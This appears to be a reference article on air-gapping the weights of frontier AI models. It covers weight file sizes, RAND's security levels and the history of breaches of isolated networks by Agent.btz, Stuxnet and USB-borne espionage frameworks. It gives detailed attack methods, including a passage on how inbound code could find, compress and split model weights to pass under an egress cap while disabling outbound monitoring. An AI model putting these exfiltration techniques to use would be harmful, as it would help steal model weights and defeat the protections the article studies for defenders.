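# Air-gapped networks for frontier model weights and the record of air-gap breaches

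## Air gaps, model weights and the sizes involved

An air-gapped network has no connection, wired or wireless, to any network outside it. Data gets in or out only when a person carries it across, usually on removable media such as a disk, tape or USB drive. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and the operators of some industrial plants have relied on such networks for decades. Security researchers now ask whether air gaps could also protect the weights of frontier AI models, which are models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

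In security, such a theft is called exfiltration, which means getting data out of a protected network without permission. An air gap makes exfiltration harder because a remote intruder has no connection over which to send the data. It also interferes with most of what a developer wants to do with a model. The weights of a large model take up terabytes (a terabyte, TB, is a trillion bytes), and their size partly determines how much protection the developer can keep while still doing those things.

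### What counts as an air gap

The usual definition comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), part of the numbered series in which internet engineers record standards and terms. Two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and any data transfer between them happens "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is two computers on opposite sides of a room, with a person carrying a disk between them. The committee that sets security rules for US national security systems copied the definition word for word into the government's glossary (CNSS, 2015).

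Under this definition, data can cross an air gap, but only if a person moves it. Shirey adds that if the two computers belong to different security domains, carrying the disk across may also involve raising or lowering the classification of its contents, and then somebody has to decide what may leave.

The 2007 wording mentions only physical connection, so it is unclear whether a radio link is allowed. Participants on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates agree on common rules, discussed this in October 2022, and one proposal added the words "or wirelessly". Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, wanted a stricter rule under which nobody could overcome the separation without physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where no cable belongs. The worry was that people would read "no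 wireless connection" as something they could achieve in software. A server with its Wi-Fi switched off in a menu would meet the looser definition but not Josefowitz's. The strict test is the right one for model weights because an attacker who has taken control of the server can switch the Wi-Fi back on but cannot install a radio remotely.

Official usage also varies. *Logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, draws on the same CNSS document and gives "air gap" as the common name for the point where an authorised person reviews output before it leaves a system. An "air gap" in an older government text may therefore mean human review. Vendors use the term even more broadly. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and says the logical and cloud kinds offer less robust security. TechTarget's *air gapping* describes logical air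 gaps as separation within a single network by means such as encryption and access rules. Systems separated this way are still connected to each other through the network.

Three weaker arrangements often borrow the name, and they fail in different ways.

A firewalled network stays connected to other networks but filters the traffic. NIST defines a firewall as a device or program that controls the flow of traffic between networks with different security postures. The firewall has to let some traffic through for the link to be useful. An attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall, or steals the credentials of someone whose traffic it lets through, can use the same link.

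A data diode is a link that lets data travel in only one direction. NIST's *Data Diode* defines it by that property alone, but the hardware should enforce it. A typical design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a sensor at the other, so the receiving side cannot transmit. Ordinary network software expects replies, so products usually add a layer that imitates them. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* describes this combination of hardware that cannot send anything back and software that replicates databases and emulates servers on each side. A diode that points inward lets datasets and updates enter an isolated network and gives stolen weights no way back out, though malicious code can enter with the updates. A diode that points outward can carry weights as easily as logs or answers. In both cases data moves automatically over a physical link, so a network with a data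 diode does not have an air gap in Shirey's sense.

An egress cap leaves a link open but limits how much data can leave in a given time, and ideally hardware enforces the limit. Under a cap, the time needed to steal data grows in proportion to its size. A cap can therefore do a lot to protect a very large secret, but it does nothing for a small one such as a password or a page of source code, which will pass under any cap that still lets the network do useful work.

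### What weights are, and what has to read them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. RAND (2024), a study that shaped most later work on the subject, also counts the biases, which are constants the network adds. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the highest level of protection for AI data centres, described weights in the talk *Security* as massive matrices in those data centres. Thiergart said copies were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

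RAND singled out the weights for protection because they concentrate a model's value. Reproducing a frontier model takes computing power, training data and unpublished improvements in method; RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the safety training that the developer put in before release. RAND sees no value in securing copies of weights that a developer has already published, because anyone can download them.

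Four activities have to read the weights, and they strain an isolated network in different places.

Training repeatedly reads and rewrites all of the model's weights. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, and the training software works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, applies the changes and moves on to the next batch. The developer saves checkpoints along the way, each a full copy of the model. Fine-tuning is the same process applied to a finished model with a smaller, more specialised set of data.

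Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word; three words make about four tokens), and every token requires another pass through the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights on each pass. The specification sheet for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), of which 104 billion are active for each token. Most of the parameters are in "experts". Each of the main layers has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. This saves computation, but the next token may need different experts, so the machines that serve the model still hold all the weights, and a defender has to guard all of them.

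Interpretability is research into how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers read the weights directly, record intermediate values during a computation, and change some of them to see what happens. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy. Such an interface works well for customer service, which only needs to send and receive text, but is poorly suited to interpretability, which depends mostly on flexible access.

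RAND classifies the use of model weights by setting instead of by activity: training, research on trained models, the developer's own internal use, a public service over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. In on-premises deployment, a copy of the weights leaves the developer's building, so the developer's air gap does not protect that copy.

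### How large the file is

The size of a weight file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A common uncompressed format uses 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 1.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 3.6 TB. Rounding each weight to one of the few values that 4 bits can express reduces this to 0.9 TB. This rounding, called quantization, reduces accuracy somewhat, but often so little that developers ship models that way.

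Frontier developers in the United States rarely publish parameter counts, so the firmest figures come from open-weight models. In July 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described Kimi K3 as the world's largest such model by parameter count. The weights came out later that month, and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gave the download size as 1.56 TB. Dividing that by its 2.8 trillion parameters gives about 4.5 bits per parameter. This agrees with hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026), which lists the weights as MXFP4, a 4-bit format. MXFP4 adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits. The remainder presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

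Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters. Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home, 问舟 (2026) put the model at about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

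| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.8 trillion | 16 | 3.6 TB | arithmetic |
| Worked example | 1.8 trillion | 4 | 0.9 TB | arithmetic |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | about 4.5 | 1.56 TB | Willison |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 16 | about 5.6 TB | 问舟 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 4 | about 1.4 TB | 问舟 |

The best evidence for the size of closed models is a passing phrase in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The report lists limits on outbound bandwidth among the company's security controls and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The passage doesn't name a model or a number format. Two terabytes could hold a trillion parameters at 16 bits or four trillion at 4 bits, so the phrase gives the rough size of the file a thief would have to copy (a few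 terabytes, at least in the form Anthropic had in mind) but not the number of parameters.

RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would keep growing and that their size would make theft easier to monitor or prevent. The Kimi figures complicate this a little, because Kimi K3 has more than 1.5 times as many parameters as the 1.8-trillion-parameter example, but its published file is less than half the size of that example at 16 bits. The amount of data a thief has to move is the parameter count, which has grown, multiplied by the bits per parameter, which have fallen.

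A few terabytes is also not much data for ordinary equipment. A one-gigabit-per-second line, which is common in offices, moves 0.9 TB in two hours and 3.6 TB in eight, and a single portable drive can hold all of Kimi K3. Size is therefore most useful as a defense against a remote thief who has to send the file over a slow, closely monitored link, and it hardly hinders someone who can plug in a drive and walk out with the copy.

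It also doesn't help protect a laboratory's other secrets, so a network that isolates the weights may still leak the knowledge of how to make them. RAND notes that a model's architecture is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer could memorize it and leave. Thiergart makes the same point about algorithmic discoveries, some of which come down to a couple of lines of code.

### RAND's five security levels

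Whether a given design is good enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each:

- SL1 should stop amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop professional but opportunistic attackers, such as a capable hacking group that spends only moderate effort on the target.
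- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind they can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful of them.

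RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it asks only that one could plausibly make that claim. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but hardly at all about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An SL5 label is therefore a considered judgement about a design, which nobody has confirmed by experiment.

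Thiergart personally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Anthropic's own account from February 2026 is consistent with that. The company designed the protections for its most capable models against most non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded states with novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 already requires protection against insiders.

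### Isolation against use

An air gap appeals at SL5 because it removes the remote attacker's route altogether, and it works best when nothing crosses it. But a frontier model in a network that nothing crosses would be of little use. Research needs a steady supply of training data (rumoured to be more than 10 TB for GPT-4, according to RAND), software libraries, security updates and replacement parts from outside, and its results have to come out in some form. A public service has to receive questions and send answers at all hours, usually within seconds, which is too fast for carrying disks.

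RAND only partly resolved this conflict. Its SL5 benchmark specifies complete network isolation of the weights "except for production use", which includes serving paying customers. RAND called for more research into how a developer could serve a model and still meet the standard. A year later, Thiergart listed whether inference can continue at SL5 at all as an unsolved problem.

Incoming traffic may carry an attacker's code, and outgoing traffic may carry the weights, a little at a time, since a connection that can send answers to users can also send pieces of a stolen model. A developer who wants to keep serving the public from behind a barrier has to know how few bytes the answers need and how small a thief could compress the model.

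## How Agent.btz and Stuxnet reached isolated networks

The two best-known attacks on isolated networks are Agent.btz, which got into classified US military networks in 2008, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. People with legitimate access probably carried them in on equipment they used for ordinary work.

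### Agent.btz and Operation Buckshot Yankee

The US deputy secretary of defense gave the official account two years later. Lynn (2010), in *Defending a New Domain*, wrote that somebody put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code on the drive copied itself onto a network of Central Command, the headquarters for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Pentagon news report on one of Lynn's talks, says that someone was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

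The worm was crude. It copied itself onto any drive plugged into an infected computer and relied on autorun, a Windows feature that started a program on a drive as soon as the drive went in. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) identified it as a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated "Risk Level 1: Very Low". Switching off autorun would have kept it from spreading.

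*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reconstructs the discovery of Agent.btz from interviews with about two dozen officials and other people who knew of the operation. The worm had circulated on the internet for months before it turned up on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008. In October, a young analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed odd signals inside SIPRNet, the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material. The signals came from an infected machine that was "beaconing", or sending out short messages to try to reach its controller for instructions on which files to take and how to send them. The NSA team also found the worm on JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence.

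Within a day of alerting the agency's director, the team had written a program that answered the worm's beacon with an order to shut down, driven a server by truck to another agency's office, and tested the program there. Cleaning the real networks took far longer, because staff had to take infected computers offline one at a time and reformat their disks. The military called the effort Operation Buckshot Yankee, and Shachtman wrote that it lasted nearly 14 months. It was slow partly because nobody knew what was on the network. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers there were and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month.

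The Pentagon banned USB drives throughout the department from November 2008 until February 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, published days after the ban began, described officers in Iraq and Afghanistan who wore drives loaded with crucial information on lanyards. According to Nakashima, units had relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share reports, and many officers resented the ban. The drives had become a way to move data between networks that the military had deliberately separated. Researchers at a laboratory that isolates its weights will need to move datasets and results just as much, so the laboratory has to give them an approved way to do it (a later section covers the procedures) or expect them to find their own.

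### The first drive, the sender and the data

Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, but never identified the first one. One former official told Nakashima they were fairly confident that someone had used a public computer kiosk. Most likely, a soldier, official or contractor used a drive at an internet café in Afghanistan, where most of the infections were, and then plugged it into a classified machine. In another popular account, a foreign agency left the drive in the car park of a US base. The Russian security firm Kaspersky, which analysed the worm in 2014, had heard several accounts and could not vouch for any. The difference matters for attribution because a drive left in a car park implies that somebody chose the target, while an infection at a café could have been chance.

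Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it. Some of the military staff who had cleaned up the infection doubted this. One officer told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but added, "But who knows?" Lynn replied that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service and declined to give the evidence. Some former officials suggested to Nakashima that Russian organised crime had written it to collect anything it could sell. Russia called the accusation groundless.

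The technical evidence suggests a Russian origin but does not prove it. Kaspersky found that Turla, an espionage toolset, gave its log files the same names as Agent.btz and encrypted them with the same key. But researchers had published the key in 2008, so Turla's developers could have copied it. In a joint advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and its partners attributed the Turla toolset to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. EuRepoC's *Turla* (2023), a profile of the group behind the toolset, lists the Central Command breach among the group's operations. This makes a Russian state origin more likely than it looked in 2010. It is less clear that the sender was targeting the Pentagon, because Kaspersky was still detecting the worm in 107 countries in 2013, most often in Russia.

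It is also uncertain whether any classified data left the networks. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control". Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that the worm had reached its controller or delivered secret documents. An officer told Shachtman it was unclear how much information the worm had collected and whether any got out.

Data could also leave on the USB drives that brought Agent.btz in, without an internet connection on the classified side. Kaspersky describes a hidden file that the worm wrote to every drive to store data it could not send over the internet. The file held details of the infected computer and a log of the worm's activity. When someone plugged the drive into another infected machine, the worm there copied the file. The descriptions of machines in it took up little space. A later espionage program, Red October,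 searched USB drives for these files, so its developers evidently thought them worth having.

Writers often cite Agent.btz as a breach of an air gap, and Nakashima describes networks like the ones it infected as typically air-gapped. Shachtman, however, wrote that SIPRNet and JWICS had "only the thinnest of connections" to the public internet. Shirey's definition counts even a thin connection as a connection, so it is uncertain whether these networks had a true air gap, though the malware's method of entry would have worked either way.

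### How Stuxnet got into Natanz

The Natanz plant enriches uranium by spinning a uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, arranged in cascades of 164. Small industrial computers from Siemens, called controllers, run the valves and motors. Engineers program the controllers from Windows computers, often laptops, using Siemens's Step 7 software. Neither the controllers nor these computers normally connect to the internet, so an attacker had to get code onto a computer that somebody would later connect to a controller.

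The earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through infected Step 7 project files, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, a Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. They found that it was in development by November 2005 and had been released by November 2007. Langner (2013) concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that someone had to install this version by hand, most likely on a portable engineering computer, or pass along an infected project file on a USB stick.

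Six years later, journalists reported who may have helped get Stuxnet into Natanz. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company and sent back data that helped the programmers target the code. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either installed the code from a USB drive or infected the computer of another engineer, who then carried it in.

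The story rests on four intelligence sources, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*. Modderkolk returned to it in a Dutch newspaper in January 2024, and Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* describes the debate that followed over how much Dutch ministers and parliament had known. The two reports share an author, so the second does not independently confirm the first. But both fit the technical evidence well, since Langner had already inferred from the code alone that Stuxnet's first version needed a person to deliver it.

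In 2009 the attackers switched to a new version that spread by itself across local networks and on USB drives, using several Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Langner took this as a sign that the attackers had lost direct access to authorised staff, or that other firms now installed the equipment they were targeting. So the attackers infected companies that worked with Iranian industry and waited for someone to carry the worm inside.

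Each copy of Stuxnet contained a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011) used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, in five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. Symantec withheld their names, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them with varying confidence. Four were industrial automation firms: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which had developed Iran's centrifuges.

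Removable drives seem to have mattered most at the end of the route. The worm reached its first computer, at Foolad Technic, about 12 hours after it was compiled, which Kaspersky thought was too soon for it to have arrived by USB stick. In a reconstruction it labelled speculation, Symantec described the worm spreading over company networks and then crossing by removable drive to a programming computer "that is never connected to an untrusted network". Langner sees contractors as the main route into the plant, because their security was weaker and they sooner or later connected their laptops and USB sticks to its most critical systems, with no guard to stop them. Nobody has published a log tracing the worm from one of the five companies into the plant, so the final step remains an inference, though a strong one.

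An isolated AI cluster would also need outside people. Chip suppliers, cooling engineers and software vendors may bring in their own diagnostic equipment, so an attacker who cannot breach the laboratory directly can target its least careful supplier.

### What it did to the centrifuges

The 2007 version attacked the system that protects the cascades when a centrifuge fails. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them in a loop to the control room while it closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave. The rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately avoided a sudden mass failure, which Iranian engineers would have investigated, and aimed to make the rotors wear out early. Consistent with this, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev.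 1* (2013) reports that the code closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, which could damage many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

The later version changed the rotors' speed. One sequence ordered an increase from about 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 over 15 minutes. About a month later, another ordered the rotors to slow to 120 revolutions per minute and speed back up, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the top speed was close to the mechanical limit of the aluminium rotor. They added that the motors might not have reached either extreme in the time allowed.

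Langner's analysis shows that this version suspended the controller's normal program, so the last speed reading stayed in memory and any screen that displayed it would have shown a steady, normal value. Many accounts say that this version also replayed recorded readings, but the analysis shows that it did not. Langner notes that staff could have heard the centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

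### How much damage

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage at Natanz is 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues derived it from reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the plant. The number of centrifuges installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By the following February, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Up to 10 percent of these centrifuges broke in a normal year, so Natanz lost roughly as many in a few months as it would normally lose in a year.

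Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the failures. A bad batch of parts could also have caused them, and the team could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment that Stuxnet targeted. Iran's president admitted only to problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Langner also warns that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* gives a higher figure of around 2,000, but the IAEA data better supports the lower one.

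Iran recovered quickly. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) describes IAEA cameras recording workers as they hauled out crates of broken machines and brought in hundreds of new ones. According to the newspaper Dawn, Albright's institute concluded in February 2011 that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but "did not stop it or even delay" the build-up of enriched uranium. Langner estimated that the attack set Iran's programme back two years. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the institute was describing the uranium stockpile and Langner the whole programme. Langner also thought that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by no more than two years, since it kept thousands of spares.

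### How it got out

A Belarusian antivirus firm found Stuxnet in June 2010, and by the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. Langner argues that an infected controller could not have passed the worm to a laptop, because the controller held only the sabotage code and not the code for spreading. He therefore rejects the popular explanation that a programming error let the worm jump from a controller at Natanz to an engineer's laptop, which later went online.

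Ordinary business contacts are enough to explain the spread. Contractors who worked at Natanz also connected to other clients' networks, and those clients had contractors of their own. Some of these firms also linked their offices through private connections over the internet, which carried the worm abroad. Kaspersky traced the largest outbreak to Behpajooh, which the attackers infected in March 2010. A month later the worm reached what was probably the network of Iran's largest steelmaker, and by July it was in Russian and Belarusian companies. Kaspersky blames errors or design flaws for the loss of control. Langner thinks the attackers expected the spread and accepted it, since they had designed Stuxnet to report each infected computer's name and address to their servers whenever it could get online.

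Most of Stuxnet's known spread began at the contractors and did not need to pass through Natanz, so the worldwide infections are weak evidence that anything can get out of an isolated site.

### Why stealing weights is a different problem

Stuxnet needed only one successful delivery to sabotage Natanz, and almost no data had to come back out. Symantec reasoned that the attackers built everything the sabotage required into the worm because they did not expect the key computer to have an outbound connection. This meant the attackers could not have called it off. Iran blocked traffic to their servers in August 2010, and Langner points out that the worm kept working without them.

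A thief who wants a model's weights has to get into the isolated network and then carry terabytes out. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take 195 loads on 8-gigabyte USB sticks, a plausible size for the drives on those officers' lanyards. Agent.btz could pass a small log from drive to drive without its carriers noticing, but it could hardly have filled nearly 200 of their drives that way. A single modern portable drive can hold all of the weights, but the thief still needs a drive that can be carried from a machine with access to the weights to an internet-connected machine, and enough time to fill it.

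Langner listed air gaps, antivirus software and security patches among the remedies that people proposed after Stuxnet because they had misunderstood the attack. His criticism of air gaps is fair for sabotage, since the contractors carried the malware across the gap, but less so for theft, which also requires getting data out.

A willing insider with removable media can still move data in bulk. Nakashima notes that the defenses the Pentagon built after Agent.btz did not prevent the transfer of "massive amounts of information" from a classified network to the anti-secrecy group WikiLeaks. The government charged an Army intelligence analyst who had authorised access. Of the incidents here, this is the closest to the theft of model weights.

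The size of the weights also does not protect against code that comes in to do damage. Operators at Natanz judged the plant by readings from controllers that the attackers had taken over. Engineers similarly judge a training job by error rates and test scores that the same cluster computes. Code that slightly corrupted the training data or the updates to the weights, while the logs still looked normal, might waste months of computing or leave a fault in the finished model. This is an inference from industrial machinery to machine learning, but the method carries over and might be easier to rehearse. Langner believes that Stuxnet's developers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas. An attacker could practise on rented AI chips with an open-weight model, though the laboratory's own training software would still be hard to replicate.

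The best protection is a measurement that the compromised system cannot alter. In the Stuxnet case, the sound of the rotors would have been one. During training, developers could repeat a sample of the steps on separate machines running different software and compare the results.

Inbound code can also prepare a theft. Stuxnet collected information about the Step 7 projects on the computers it infected, Kaspersky found, and Symantec suggested that an early version might have fetched the plans its authors needed. Another program shows how little separates the two purposes. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, in *W32.Duqu*, described a threat nearly identical to Stuxnet, written by the same people or by others with its source code, that did espionage instead of sabotage. (Espionage malware made specifically for isolated networks is the subject of the next section.)

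A software update could carry code like this into a weight enclave, the innermost part of the network, where machines read the weights directly. Before any data left, the code could find the weights, compress them, split them into pieces small enough to pass under an egress cap, and disable the software that counts outgoing data. It could do all this without sending a beacon, the signal that exposed Agent.btz. An insider would then only have to collect the prepared data.

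## Espionage malware built for isolated networks, 2005 to 2026

Agent.btz and Stuxnet belong to a small group of malware that can pass data across an air gap. In December 2021 the Slovak security firm ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known examples and counted 17, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. It called them frameworks because each is a set of programs that do different jobs on different machines.

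### What ESET counted

ESET's researchers initially disagreed about what "air-gapped malware" meant. They settled on malware with a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, which either only carries stolen data out or also carries commands in. They worked mostly from the published findings of more than ten organisations and did some analysis of their own to clarify technical details.

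All 17 frameworks were built for some form of espionage, ran on Windows, and used USB drives to move data in and out. More than 75 percent used malicious shortcut files or autorun files on the drives, either to infect the first isolated machine or to spread from it. Agent.btz relied on autorun. Shortcut files, which normally just point to another file, can exploit flaws in how Windows handles them, and the flaw that Stuxnet used let the attacker's code run without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws of this kind in the decade before the study. The study's leader says in Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* that many of the frameworks used flaws that already had a patch. Isolated machines often get patches late because somebody has to carry them in.

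ESET found no case in which attackers had moved data by sound, light, radio or any other covert physical means. People have alleged such attacks, but nobody has publicly documented a confirmed one. (The next section covers the laboratory demonstrations.)

The developers were all well-resourced groups of the kind that states typically sponsor. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* attributes the Fanny framework to Equation Group, for example, and USBferry to Tropic Trooper. The targets were sensitive. Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper’s USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks* describes attacks on the isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries.

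ESET's count of 17 depends on its definition. MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques has an entry, *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, that includes two programs not among the 17, Machete and SPACESHIP, which copy files onto removable drives. ESET's definition also excludes insiders who copy files to a drive without malware, which is how the largest theft in this section happened.

### The round trip

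Most of the frameworks are what ESET calls "connected": the attackers work remotely, through an infected computer that has internet access, and rely on an unwitting user to carry a drive between that computer and the isolated one. The oldest known example is USBStealer, which the espionage group Sednit, also called Fancy Bear, used mainly against government institutions in Eastern Europe. ESET (2014) dated its earliest sample to May 2005 and described how its most complex version worked:

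1. The attackers infect a connected computer. When someone plugs in a USB drive, the malware copies itself onto the drive and leaves an empty file there, which marks the drive as one that visits an online machine.
2. The user plugs the drive into an isolated computer. The malware installs itself, writes that computer's name on the drive, and starts gathering interesting files in a local folder.
3. The drive returns to the connected computer. The attackers read the name, which tells them that they have reached an isolated machine, and put encrypted commands for it on the drive.
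4. The drive goes back to the isolated computer, where the malware copies the gathered files onto it and carries out the commands. The attackers collect the files the next time the drive is in the connected computer.

Someone therefore has to plug the drive into the connected computer three times and the isolated one twice before the first files get out. The speed of the theft depends on how often the user moves the drive between the two, and the theft fails if nobody uses the same drive on both. About half of the 17 frameworks have a simpler channel that only carries data out, so the malware follows fixed instructions and the attackers can't update it or ask for anything else.

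USBStealer used this slow channel selectively. It automatically collected encryption keys and files whose names appeared on a short list. Those names appeared almost nowhere on the internet, so ESET concluded that the attackers knew their targets very precisely. The attackers could also request a list of recently changed files and choose which ones to retrieve. The same method would suit a thief seeking passwords or training code, but model weights are of little use until the thief has nearly all of them.

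### Frameworks that need a person on site

Rarer frameworks, which ESET calls "offline," involve no internet-connected computer. An operator or collaborator at the site prepares the drive, runs the malware on the isolated machine and takes the data away. The Hacker News (2021) gives Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron as examples. The first two are known only from Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017.

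Security firms have been able to study ProjectSauron directly. Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron* describes an espionage platform that was active from June 2011 to April 2016 and infected more than 30 organisations in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and possibly Italian-speaking countries. The attackers reformatted USB drives to reserve several hundred megabytes at the end for a hidden partition that Windows does not recognise. A rule admitting only registered drives would not have helped, because these drives were registered. Kaspersky recorded "a few cases" in which ProjectSauron got into air-gapped networks. Kaspersky also wrote that the attackers waited for somebody to attach a drive to a compromised networked machine, which sounds more like a connected framework, so the classification is open to doubt.

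Ramsay, one of the four frameworks from 2020, gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder on the infected machine. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reports that ESET could not identify the component that extracted the files or determine how the operators retrieved them. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2020) suggested that Ramsay might collect files for weeks until an accomplice came to the machine. If the disk was not encrypted, the accomplice could start the computer from a removable drive and copy the files. The researcher thought this plausible because the visit would be very short.

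### GoldenJackal, SnakeDisk and Ruby Jumper

In October 2024, ESET described two campaigns by GoldenJackal, a little-known group that spies on governments and diplomats. The first targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019. A program ESET named GoldenDealer ran on both connected and isolated computers and marked each USB drive so it could recognise those used in both. It used those drives to send a description of the isolated computer to the attackers and to bring back programs to run there. Somebody at the embassy probably had to start the first infection by clicking on a program disguised as a folder. After that, GoldenDealer automatically ran any program it received.

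On the connected side, the researchers also found a component that took files from the drive and uploaded them. They never found the component that must have copied those files from the isolated computer to the drive, and they did not learn how the group first got into the embassy. The transfer of files out of the isolated computer is therefore an inference, though the uploading component has no other obvious purpose.

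The second campaign targeted a national government body in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024. GoldenJackal had built a new set of tools and gave infected computers different jobs. Some collected files from USB drives, some passed them around the local network, and others sent them out by email or uploaded them to Google Drive. One of the collecting programs took only documents and scripts of up to 20 megabytes changed in the previous two weeks, but ignored those limits for files with words such as "pass", "login" or "key" in their names. Another discarded emails from a long list of senders, many of them newsletters and press offices. ESET could not link the group to a state. It noted that some of the code's wording resembled that of Russian-speaking developers but treated this as weak evidence.

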